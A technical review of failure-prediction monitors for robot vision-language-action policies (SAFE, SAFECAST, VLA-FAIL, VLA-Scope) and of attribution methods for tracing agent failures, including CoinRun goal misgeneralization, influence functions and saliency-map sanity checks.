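A developer who can collect failures safely can train a monitor to recognize them. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a small network that takes another model's internal features as input. The probe uses features from the last layer of a VLA model, before they become actions, and outputs a failure score. The developer labels each training rollout only as a success or a failure, without marking when it went wrong.

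One version of the score is a running total:

s_t = σ(g(e_1)) + … + σ(g(e_t)),

where e_t stands for the features at step t, g is the probe and σ converts its output to a number between 0 and 1. Training pushes the total up in failed rollouts and down in successful ones. Another version uses a network with a memory of earlier steps and doesn't add up the scores.

The idea came from a plot of one VLA model's features. During failures on different tasks, the features moved into the same region, so a probe trained on some tasks might work on others. Gu and colleagues tested this by holding out whole tasks. Averaged over four simulated set-ups, the running total reached an AUROC of 0.78 on the held-out tasks and 0.81 on the training tasks. The best competing method, which measured distances between features, reached 0.74 on the held-out tasks. SAFE adds less than a millisecond per decision.

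A running total keeps growing for as long as the rollout lasts. If successful rollouts end early and failed ones continue to the time limit, the total can separate them partly by length. This effect probably doesn't explain most of SAFE's result, since the version without a running total reached 0.77. But both figures use the highest score in the whole rollout, so they don't show how early SAFE could have separated failures from successes.

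### When calibration and deployment differ

SAFE also sets its thresholds with conformal prediction, so it needs calibration rollouts that resemble those in deployment. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE on rollouts that differed from its calibration data. In simulation, they trained and calibrated it on standard tasks and tested it on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the cameras, lighting and layouts. On a real arm, the test rollouts added new objects, new tasks and clutter. Their own version of SAFE, also called SAFECAST, adds rollouts with distracting objects and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data.

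With the policy π0 on the real arm, Rajaprakash and colleagues report a "ROC-AUC" of 0.26 for SAFE and 0.38 for SAFECAST. The usual chance level of 0.5 doesn't apply to these scores, because an ordinary AUROC covers every threshold, with false alarm rates from 0 to 1, and they calculated the area only over a limited set of conformal thresholds. If the highest false alarm rate in such a set is 0.6, the area can't exceed 0.6, and random guessing scores about 0.6²/2 = 0.18. In their table, a detector that always predicts failure scores 0, whereas its ordinary AUROC would be 0.5.

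The figures therefore don't show that SAFE is worse than chance. SAFECAST's improvement is also hard to interpret, because the area can grow when the thresholds reach higher false alarm rates, even if the scores separate failures from successes no better.

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, is easier to compare. These values are averages over target false alarm rates from 10% to 90%.

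| Policy and setting | Always predict failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

For π0 on the real arm, always predicting failure gets an F1 of 0.73, higher than either monitor. This is partly because constant alarms score well on F1 when failures are common, and a score of 0.73 implies that about 58% of those rollouts failed. But SAFE also performed seriously badly. Its F1 was 0.17 with a 10% target for false alarms, so it caught at most about a quarter of the failures.

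A shortage of data may be as much to blame as the changed conditions. For π0 on the real arm, SAFE's probe was trained on only 44 rollouts, and 14 successful ones were available to set its thresholds, whereas Gu and colleagues had collected 60 rollouts for each of 13 real-robot tasks. SAFECAST's extra rollouts made the small π0 dataset both larger and more varied, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more variety.

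More variety doesn't always help. When Rajaprakash and colleagues replaced the original distracting objects and paraphrases with changes in lighting, table surface and grammar, the monitors generally did worse. A developer still has to guess which changes the robot will encounter.

### One warning sign or both

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) raises an alarm if either of its two scores is high, whereas FIPER requires two warning signs. One score is the Mahalanobis distance of a VLA model's features from its training data. The other is a simplified version of Sentinel's consistency check, which needs no extra samples because it compares each new plan with the overlapping part of the previous one. The monitor adds 1% to 2% to the time of each decision and doesn't need examples of failure.

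Suppose each of two scores catches 80% of failures and gives false alarms in 10% of successes, and the scores are independent within each group. Raising an alarm only when both scores flag a rollout catches 64% of failures with 1% false alarms, while raising one when either does catches 96% with 19% false alarms. If the conformal guarantee limits each score's false alarms to a fraction δ of successful rollouts, accepting either score's alarm allows up to 2δ, so a developer who wants to keep the original limit must halve δ for each score.

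FIPER's results favour requiring both scores to indicate failure before raising an alarm. When Römer and colleagues let either score raise one, using their best-scoring threshold, FIPER caught every failure but also flagged 95% of successful runs. VLA-FAIL's scores appear to complement each other better. The consistency check worked well when the arm moved jerkily, and the feature distance worked better when the arm kept retrying the same action. This observation is encouraging for cases like the hovering arm, but it is only qualitative.

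Combining VLA-FAIL's scores made its performance more even across tasks but didn't always improve it. On one block task with the policy π0.5, the area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect) was 0.95 for the consistency check alone and 0.81 for the combination. Seligmann and colleagues compared VLA-FAIL with FIPER's action score but not with the full FIPER method, so their results don't show which rule is better.

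VLA-FAIL can miss a policy that confidently does the wrong thing, such as stopping early or ignoring its instruction. Rajaprakash and colleagues saw π0 ignore instructions when they told it to put a bowl anywhere except on the plate. Its success rate dropped from over 90% to between 50% and 60%. An arm that smoothly puts the bowl on the plate anyway is unlikely to raise either score much. A monitor has to compare the result with the instruction to catch this failure.

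### Predicting from a partial rollout

Failed rollouts often last longer than successful ones, so a fair test of early prediction compares them at the same step. Zhu and colleagues did this with VLA-Scope, whose failure predictor had an AUROC of 0.85 on the 1,400 changed rollouts after 60 of a possible 220 actions. No rollout could have run out of time by then, so the predictor could not have used timeouts to identify failures.

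VLA-Scope predicts failure in two stages. A classifier first uses the opening image and instruction to detect unfamiliar inputs and assign each to one of seven types of change, such as camera or lighting. For unfamiliar inputs only, a logistic regression then updates the estimated risk of failure after each action, using the type of change, 14 statistics of the actions so far and an average of the policy's internal features. The statistics include how abruptly the commands change and how often the gripper switches between opening and closing. Without the internal features, the AUROC after 60 actions was 0.79.

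The 0.85 figure describes the second stage on its own, because Zhu and colleagues applied it to every changed rollout, including those that the first stage would have missed. In the complete system, the first stage flags 85% of changed inputs, but only 61% of those with a changed layout. Rollouts that it doesn't flag never receive a risk score. These include rollouts that start normally and go wrong later, so the complete system would miss the familiar-looking errors that Guérin and colleagues warned about. A developer could avoid this by running the second stage on every rollout, but would need to train and test it on familiar rollouts too.

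The test also held out whole tasks but not types of change. For example, the predictor had trained on other tasks with a moved camera before it was tested on a new task with the same change. Its performance on a type of change outside the seven it trained on is unknown.

### Whether an alarm leaves time to act

Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish predicting a failure, where the alarm comes before it, from detecting one afterwards. When Römer and colleagues summed Sentinel's consistency score over the whole rollout, accuracy could rise but alarms came much later. This was mainly because failed rollouts last longer, so a timer could work about as well.

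FIPER's sliding windows are meant to prevent this, but the best-scoring windows were 25 and 50 steps long. No rollout of the chair task lasted more than 22 steps, so on that task both windows covered everything since the start. The thresholds varied with time, which reduces the effect of length, but the result is weak evidence for using only recent steps.

VLA-FAIL's evaluation includes a timing measure that gives lower, better scores to precise and early alarms and treats a missed failure as an alarm at the very end. On LIBERO-Plus with the X-VLA policy, Sentinel's consistency check separated failures from successes almost perfectly, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 1.00, compared with 0.94 for VLA-FAIL. But VLA-FAIL did better on the timing measure, scoring 0.18 compared with 0.31 for Sentinel's check.

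How early an alarm must come depends on the failure. Suppose an arm carries out ten actions a second and computes a new plan, and therefore a new score, every eight actions, or 0.8 seconds. A cup that slips out of the gripper 75 cm above the floor lands in about 0.4 seconds, so an alarm that depends on seeing it slip comes too late. If the arm is slowly reaching for the wrong cup, a monitor has several chances to stop it. If the arm is only hovering, nothing breaks, and even a late alarm saves some time.

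Some failures give no early sign. In FIPER's rope-folding task, the researchers sometimes twisted the rope, which changed how it bent. The change became visible only after the arm had put down one end and the rope sprang back, so no monitor could have predicted a resulting failure from the first image.

Gu and colleagues marked by hand when each simulated failure happened and concluded that SAFE could raise an alarm beforehand. But in their two examples of failure on the real robot, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped. Seligmann and colleagues did not mark a moment of failure, because any choice is arbitrary when a policy can try again. Chen and colleagues' failure boundary is a more useful reference point, but locating it requires restarting the policy many times from the same state, which is practical mainly in simulation.

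These studies evaluated alarms on rollouts whose final outcome was known, so their results don't show how many failures an intervention would have prevented. Stopping may not help if the arm is already holding a cup at a bad angle, and a fallback that puts the cup down needs time and a clear space. If failures would be harmless, a developer can measure the benefit by intervening on a random half of the alarms and letting the other rollouts continue. The rollouts that continue show how often an alarm is followed by failure, and the difference in failure rate between the two halves shows how many failures the intervention prevented.

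## Using attribution to find failures

A failure predictor can warn that a rollout is going wrong, but its score rarely identifies the cause. Attribution is one way to look for the cause. It assigns parts of a model's output to features of its input, to internal features or to training examples. If a developer learns that an arm's grasp depends partly on the tablecloth, they can then test the arm with a different tablecloth. Testers can't cover every combination of conditions, so attribution could help them choose which to try, as long as it leads them to weaknesses they didn't already know about.

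### What attribution computes

The developer first picks a number to explain, F(x), where x is the list of input features. F(x) might be the probability of the chosen action or the value estimate, a prediction of future reward that many reinforcement learning agents compute alongside their actions. The simplest method takes the gradient, ∂F/∂x_i, which measures how fast F changes when feature i changes slightly. A heat map of these gradients over an image is called a saliency map.

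Integrated gradients adds up the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input x′, often all zeros, to the real input:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

The results for all the features add up to F(x) − F(x′), so the method divides the whole change in output among them. A perturbation method instead replaces one feature, for instance by blurring part of the image, and measures the effect:

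P_i = F(x) − F(x with feature i replaced).

Here is an invented value estimate for a CoinRun agent that can see both a coin and a saw:

F = min(colour + shape, 1) − 0.4 × saw.

Colour and shape measure how much an object looks like a coin, and both equal 1. The saw is half hidden, so its feature equals 0.5, and F is 0.8. The baseline and the replacement value are both zero.

| Feature | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Perturbation |
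|---|---|---|---|
| Coin's colour | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Coin's shape | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Saw | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Either the coin's colour or its shape is enough by itself to keep the value estimate the same, so changing only one has no effect. The gradient and perturbation methods therefore give the coin no credit, although removing both features would lower the estimate by 1. Integrated gradients avoids this problem, but its results depend on the baseline. For example, with a black baseline image, a black pixel always gets zero credit, even if it belongs to the object that matters.

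### From a bad moment to a tested cause

An attribution describes one output for one input. To get from there to the cause of a failure, a developer can work through four steps:

1. Select moments when the policy failed or when something surprising happened.
2. Attribute the output that seems wrong, such as the probability of the fatal jump.
3. Form a hypothesis that predicts what would happen under other conditions.
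4. Change the input or the model accordingly and count the failures.

An agent with a value estimate V offers a convenient measure of surprise:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ is a discount slightly below 1. If the estimate jumps from 0.95 to 0.98 without a reward, δ is about 0.03. Generalised advantage estimation adds up the current and later values of δ, giving less weight to later ones. An unusually high or low total means that either something unexpected happened or the value estimate was wrong.

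The last step is essential because several hypotheses can fit the same map. If the map highlights a saw just before the agent dies, the agent may have detected the saw too late, or detected it in time but jumped badly. Moving the saw further away would help distinguish the two.

### Dissecting a CoinRun agent

In 2020, researchers carried out this whole procedure on a CoinRun agent they had trained for about two billion time steps. The agent had no memory and chose each action from a single 64 by 64 pixel image, with its speed drawn in one corner. Since only the coin gave a reward, the agent's value estimate was roughly the probability of completing the level.

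The researchers applied integrated gradients to a hidden layer rather than to the pixels. They grouped the layer's 32 channels into a few features and labelled each by looking at the image patches that activated it most. The labels included coins, saws and enemies moving left. For any frame, they could then see which objects raised the value estimate and which lowered it.

The agent failed about one level in 200. In one failure, a moving enemy briefly hid a saw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent drifted too far right, and when the saw reappeared it was too late to avoid it. In another, the platform the agent was going to land on moved below the edge of the image, and the agent fell short. In a third, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy. The researchers traced many failures to the agent's lack of memory, often combined with an unlucky random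 choice of action.

The researchers picked these cases by hand, so the cases don't show what share of failures attribution can explain. They also already knew about the failures from running the agent. Someone watching a replay might also have noticed the hidden saw, but not how it affected the value estimate.

Two other errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour, so a count of completed levels would not have revealed them. The researchers found both by using a measure of surprise to search for unusual moments, then used attribution to identify the objects responsible. In one, the value estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the model mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In the other, the estimate dropped from 94% to 85%, mainly because the model mistook the crouching agent itself for a saw.

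To test the labels, the researchers edited the model. If v is the direction in the hidden layer that represents saws, the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

removes that direction and leaves the rest unchanged. They built P into the weights of the next layer, then ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels that the agent failed, by cause.

| Version | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
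|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Saw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible saws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the saw feature made deaths by saw 34 times as common and barely changed deaths from other causes, so the agent did use this feature to avoid saws. But removing it produced only about 39% of the increase caused by making the saws invisible, so the agent must have had other ways of detecting saws besides the labelled feature. Further edits raised that share to at most about 50% without damaging the agent's other abilities.

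*Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) describes edits that repair a robot policy. When told to put a cube and then a banana into a bowl, the policy succeeded in only two of 16 simulated rollouts. It often failed because it went for the wrong object first. An edit aimed at this confusion raised its successes from 27 to 106 of 128 held-out rollouts. The diagnosis was based on the arm's movements, camera frames and internal activations, and no independent rater checked it. Still, the large improvement is good evidence that the edit changed something relevant.

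### Planted hints and chess pieces

The best argument for using attribution to find weaknesses comes from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2018). Greydanus and colleagues trained some agents on Atari frames with a few added pixels that revealed an expert's next move, and others on frames with random pixels in the same place. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but saliency maps showed that the first group relied on the added pixels.

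A tester could have exposed the shortcut by scrambling the hint pixels, but only if they already suspected those pixels. An attribution map covers the whole image, so it can draw attention to pixels that nobody suspects. However, Greydanus and colleagues had planted the hint themselves, so they knew where to look.

Their method blurs one part of the image at a time and measures the change in the policy's action probabilities π and in its value estimate V:

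S_π = ½‖π(s) − π(s′)‖² and S_V = ½(V(s) − V(s′))²,

where s is the original frame and s′ the blurred one. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, object that these scores also highlight features that have little to do with the chosen action. In chess, removing the queen makes almost every move worse, so the queen gets a high score even if she plays no part in the tactic.

Their alternative, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), starts from Q-values, the expected reward of each possible move. It converts them into probabilities with a softmax and calculates Δp, the drop in the chosen move's probability when a piece is removed. It also calculates D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities of the other moves after and before the removal, leaving out the chosen move. With K = 1/(1 + D), the piece's score is

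S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

For example, suppose an agent has three moves with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, and plays the first. If removing the queen lowers all three values by 1, the move probabilities don't change and the queen scores 0. If removing a knight lowers only the first move's value, from 2 to 0, the knight scores 0.62. If removing a pawn raises only the third move's value, from 0 to 3, the pawn still scores 0.48, although SARFA is meant to give low scores to pieces that mainly affect other moves. So the formula reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

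Puri and colleagues tested the maps by giving 40 chess players 15 puzzles each. Players solved 72% of puzzles with SARFA's maps, 57% with no map and 41% with maps from the method of Greydanus and colleagues, which suggests that a poor map can be worse than none. The paper reports 25% for a third method, by Iyer and colleagues, but also describes those maps as marginally better than no map.

These puzzles tested whether maps help people find good moves, not whether they help people find an agent's mistakes. Puri and colleagues also scored maps by how well they matched the pieces experts considered important. That standard is questionable for finding failures, because the developer most needs to know when a policy relies on something an expert would ignore. In *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* (2026), the policy whose maps looked most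 sensible to people was less robust to new backgrounds than policies with stranger maps.

### Tracing failures to demonstrations

Attribution can also run back to the training data. Influence functions estimate how an output would change if training gave one example slightly more weight. For a training example z and an output f, the influence is

Ψ(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓ is the training loss on the example and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Removing one of n examples should change the output by about −Ψ/n.

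Suppose θ is a single number, the width to which a gripper opens. Training with the loss ½(θ − z)² on demonstrations of 4, 5 and 9 cm sets θ to their average, 6 cm. H is 1 and the gradient for the 9 cm demonstration is −3, so that demonstration's influence on θ is 3. The formula predicts that removing it would change the width by −1 cm, to 5 cm. Retraining without it gives 4.5 cm. The estimated change has the right direction and roughly the right size, and it requires no retraining.

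For a robot, the developer wants to explain whether a whole rollout succeeds. Agia does this by calculating the influence of each demonstrated action on each action in a set of rollouts. The influence of a demonstration ξ is then

Ψ(ξ) = E[(R/T) Σ Σ Ψ_a],

where Ψ_a is the influence of one demonstrated action on one rollout action, the sums run over all such pairs, T is the number of steps, and R is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. A demonstration gets a low score if it made the actions in failed rollouts more likely. The same calculation appears in *CUPID* (2025), which used a single trained policy to estimate influences and suggests that averaging over several would probably be more accurate.

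In one of Agia's tests, a robot arm had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically otherwise. Both movements were equally common in the demonstrations, but the horizontal one usually occurred in front of a white background. When tested against white, the policy often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, making that book fall. The policy succeeded in 44% of 25 rollouts. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the demonstrations and retraining raised this to 84%. A competing method, which trained a classifier to tell successful rollouts from failed ones, appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book instead of the background.

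In another test, the arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle, by sliding it or by picking it up first. Two-thirds of the demonstrations used sliding. Agia then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which no camera could detect, and the policy failed every time because it always slid the bin. Curating the demonstrations raised success to between 84% and 88%. The method needed no successful rollouts, but reweighting the data could not have fixed the policy if none of the demonstrations had used a strategy that still worked.

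The method ranks demonstrations but doesn't explain the ranking, so someone still has to look at the lowest-scoring demonstrations and notice the white background. In these tests, the researchers had arranged the correlation or the change, so they knew what to look for. The scores are also noisy with few rollouts. In simulation, the rankings settled after 25 to 50 rollouts on two tasks and 50 to 100 on a harder one. Computing the scores for a full dataset takes about as much compute as training the policy. *ATHENA* (2026) adapts the approach to the VLA model π0.

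### Attribution applied to VLA models

Most attribution studies of VLA failures start from failures the researchers already know about. *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* (2025) presents heat maps of failed OpenVLA rollouts. When told to move a blue plastic bottle near a sponge, the model focused on a Coke can, an object it had often encountered in training. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (2026) analyses three wrong turns by a navigation model. In one, the model was told to pass by a stove but turned towards it, and the attribution gave more weight to "stove" than to "passing by". Both explanations are plausible, and removing the can or rewording the instruction would be a natural way to test them.

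Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, looked for a warning sign that applies across tasks. They blurred random parts of the images given to π0.5, measured how much its actions changed, and calculated what share of the most influential image patches lay in irrelevant areas such as the background. Across 41 simulated tasks, this share had a correlation of −0.77 with the success rate, the best result from five definitions of "most influential". The policy had trained on 18 of the tasks but not the other 23. If it succeeded more and relied less on the background in the familiar tasks, that difference may also explain some of the correlation. A developer could still use the measure to decide which tasks to test first.

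Perturbation methods can be hard to distinguish from ordinary robustness tests. *VLA-Trace* (2026) reports that hiding the target object lowered π0.5's success rate by 76 percentage points on average, while OpenVLA's fell most, by 69 points, when the whole robot was hidden. This suggests testing OpenVLA with the arm partly out of view. But the finding came from running the policy on altered images, as a robustness test would. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) also rerun the policy with inputs replaced, one stage of the task at a time. They start from a successful rollout, so their method identifies what success depends on rather than searching for failures.

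When several things are wrong with an image, a developer needs to know which to fix. In *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026) define the attribution to a corruption, such as fog or poor light, as the drop in the probability of failure if only that corruption were removed. They trained a model to estimate this from a single image and the instruction. For OpenVLA under both changed lighting and a changed viewpoint, the model estimated that correcting the lighting alone would lower the risk of failure by 0.04, correcting the viewpoint alone by 0.19, and correcting both by 0.86. In real rollouts, correcting both lowered it by 0.85. Changing one thing at a time would have hidden this joint effect, as with the coin's colour and shape.

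On a real robot arm, near-darkness raised the failure rate by 96 percentage points, while an extra object on the table raised it by only four. The model's estimates were 96 and three. A general-purpose AI model that received the same images gave the extra object a score of 0.35 out of 1, probably because it was easy to see. But the method covers only corruptions that the developer has labelled in training rollouts, so it can't attribute a failure to a new one.

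Other researchers attribute failures to features inside the policy. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a policy's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They named features after concepts such as "gripper near bowl" and "gripper closing next". Their alarm score s is a weighted sum of statistics z_j about these features, so it divides exactly into contributions:

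s − s̄ = Σ w_j(z_j − z̄_j),

where the bars denote averages over successful rollouts. If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near bowl" is not, the program reports that the policy decided to close the gripper too early.

The alarms worked well in simulation, with an AUROC of 0.991 for π0.5. The explanations were much less accurate. A language model that turned the contributions into a short note correctly identified the type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases for OpenVLA and about a third of cases for π0.5. A simple mechanical rule using the same record did about as well. Ahmed and colleagues blame the limited set of concepts, which did not cover every stage at which a task could fail.

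In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) copied internal activations from one task into a policy performing another. π0.5 then followed the first task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 rollouts, even though the scene was different. The researchers conclude that the policy replays movements tied to fixed positions. This helps explain the earlier benchmark finding that moving an object a few centimetres causes failure.

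Copying activations is slow because each part of the network needs its own run, so researchers often estimate the effect from gradients. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) tested this shortcut on two VLA models by altering their instructions. The estimates closely matched the real effects for GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5, so developers need to check the shortcut on their own model before relying on it.

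None of these VLA studies reports a failure that ordinary testing had missed, but most were not designed to look for one. In a direct comparison, two teams would test the same policy with the same budget, and only one could use attribution. Each team's score would be the number of distinct failures it confirmed in new rollouts. The budget should include computing time, because the method of Zhang and colleagues takes 5.2 seconds to analyse a decision that the policy makes in 0.08 seconds. In that time, the other team could run the policy for about 65 more decisions.

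## Whether attribution shows what drives behaviour

Suppose an attribution map gives a lot of credit to the coin in a CoinRun level. A developer may conclude that the agent is trying to reach the coin and will go to it anywhere. That conclusion has three premises:

1. The map correctly reflects how the output depends on the coin in this frame.
2. The output being explained, often the value estimate, determines what the agent does.
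3. The dependence continues in levels unlike the training levels.

Editing the CoinRun agent to remove its saw feature made deaths by saw far more common, which supports this kind of inference for ordinary levels. The edits don't test the third premise, because the saws were in their usual places.

### The moved coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels in which the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end. They then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They also tested the published agent from the earlier failure analysis, whose attributions had credited the coin. That agent also ran past the coin unless it happened to bump into it.

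Counting successes would have made this failure look milder than it was. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, a normally trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down got it in 55.50%. Many coins lie on the way, and the agent's small advantage may come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

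Putting the coin at a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomisation reduced it further. One early reader of the results put the first reduction at about threefold. With 2% randomised, the incentive to seek the coin was tiny, because an agent that ignored the coin but still got it in 59% of the randomised levels would lose only about 0.8% of its total reward. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find it anywhere in the level.

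The two per cent figure is not a general rule, though. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese could appear anywhere in a region around that corner, the agents kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large.

### The value estimate and the actions

A CoinRun agent's value estimate helps train its policy, but the agent doesn't use it to choose actions. An accurate explanation of the value estimate may therefore be a poor guide to the agent's behaviour.

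Langosco and colleagues tested the value estimate and the policy separately. On 950 images from different stages of levels, the value estimate was much higher near the end of the level, and adding or removing the coin made no discernible difference to it. A gradient map highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. Although these results suggest that the agent was trying to reach the wall, it did not stop there when the researchers made the wall permeable. It ran straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, even though the value estimate was highest just before it.

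The policy had apparently learned to move right, while the value estimate had learned to respond to the wall. A perfect attribution of the value estimate would have led a developer to predict that the agent would stop at the wall. The signs in the gradient map were also hard to interpret. Saws sometimes appeared to raise the value estimate, so the researchers used only the size of each attribution. They concluded that the map alone could not rule out some role for the coin.

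### Cues that always occur together

Two invented value functions show why the training levels could not settle the matter. Let c be 1 when the coin is in view and 0 otherwise, and let w be the same for the end wall:

V₁ = 0.5 + 0.5c and V₂ = 0.5 + 0.5w.

In ordinary levels the coin touches the wall, so we can treat c and w as equal in every frame. Both functions then output 0.5 until the end of the level comes into view and 1 afterwards. They make the same errors, so training on more levels of this kind would not favour either function. Which one the network learns depends on which cue is easier for it to learn. Once the coin is moved away from the wall, V₁ outputs 1 beside the coin and V₂ outputs 0.5.

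Attribution does have an advantage here, because it examines the function and not just its score. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients credits the coin under V₁ and the wall under V₂. But a network can also combine the cues. Here are two more functions, one for which either cue is enough and one that needs both:

V₃ = 0.5 + 0.5(c + w − cw) and V₄ = 0.5 + 0.5cw.

| Function | Credit to coin | Credit to wall | Output with the coin alone |
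|---|---|---|---|
| V₁, coin only | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| V₂, wall only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| V₃, either cue | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| V₄, both cues | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

V₃ and V₄ have identical attributions on every training frame, but only V₃ responds to a coin in the middle of a level. A perturbation method would distinguish them, since removing the coin lowers V₄ and leaves V₃ unchanged. However, it would assign no credit to either the coin or the wall under V₃. It also requires an image of an end wall without a coin, which the network never received in training, so its response may not reflect anything it learned.

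A heat map also cannot separate cues that belong to the same object. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. A map that highlighted the yellow line during training would have been accurate, but the developer could not have used it to tell whether the agent was following the colour or the shape.

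### A dispute about the follow-up maps

The researchers who moved the coin also used the published tools to compute attributions in the changed levels. The coin generally no longer received positive credit. One feature had clearly seemed to detect coins in ordinary levels, but in the changed levels several features responded to coins together with saws or coloured ground. This could mean the network recognised a coin mainly by its surroundings.

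A researcher from the original analysis agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but raised several problems with these maps:

- The published agent had trained on the original CoinRun, while the moved-coin levels came from a later version without the squares in the corner that display the agent's speed. The images were therefore unfamiliar in more ways than one.
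- The follow-up used the moved-coin levels both to choose which features to display and to calculate their credit. The old coin feature might still have received some credit, but too little for the program to select it. Choosing the features on ordinary levels and calculating credit on the changed ones would have tested this.
- A loss of credit could mean that the coin feature was less active, or that it was just as active but had less effect on the value estimate.
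- The example images for each feature are the ones that activate it most. Coins may appear in most of them even if the feature gives coins only a small weight.

These objections weaken the follow-up maps but not the finding about behaviour. Langosco and colleagues had trained their own agents on the later version of the game, so the missing squares can't explain why those agents ran past the coin.

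In hindsight, the original analysis contained clues to the failure. The agent's value estimate jumped because of a yellow-brown shape that looked like a coin, and the shape was next to a wall. The labelled features also included left-facing walls. A developer might have found the failure by following these clues and testing the wall and the coin separately, but nothing in the maps made that test look more urgent than many others.

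### Saliency claims tested in Atari games

Researchers have often drawn conclusions from saliency maps without experimental tests. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that relied on saliency maps. Forty of these proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, and only three of the 46 came with additional or more direct experimental evidence.

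Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own by changing the game's state rather than blurring pixels. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A map of one agent strongly highlighted a gap in the bricks, which fits the popular idea that agents learn to aim the ball through such tunnels. If the agent had a general concept of a tunnel, the highlight should have moved with the gap. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the gap became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

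This is good evidence against the general claim about the map, but weaker evidence about the agent's aim, because the test measured salience and not where the agent sent the ball. An agent could aim at gaps on both sides even if its maps looked different, for the same reason that V₃ and V₄ can behave differently while their maps look the same.

The second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was surprisingly salient. The researchers changed the number on the screen in four ways, such as holding it fixed or resetting it every few steps. The agent earned less reward, often because it died early, and how much less depended on the type of change. But the salience of the score followed almost the same pattern over time in every case. The correlation between the change in salience and the change in reward ranged from 0.041 to 0.274 and was statistically significant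 for only one of the four changes.

The maps did point to a real weakness. People playing Amidar have no reason to base their moves on the score, and few testers would think of altering it. But the maps could not predict which alterations would do the most harm.

The tests did not support the third claim, that enemies become more salient as they approach the player, although it had seemed true to the researchers when they watched the game. Over 1,000 frames, they found no substantial relation between salience and distance, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect.

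### Maps that barely depend on the model

A saliency map can look convincing even if it has little to do with the trained model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for image classifiers. The first replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the maps before and after. The second trains a network on shuffled labels, so that it has to memorise them, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A method that explains what a model has learned should give clearly different maps in both tests.

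Plain gradients passed the randomisation test, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on their way back through the network, failed because it gave almost the same map however many layers the researchers had randomised. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without any training.

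The signs of the integrated gradients attributions lost their relation to the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the outline of a bird was still visible after many layers had been randomised. The method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so the image shapes the map. A developer who checks only whether the highlighted region looks sensible could therefore accept a map of a network that has learned nothing.

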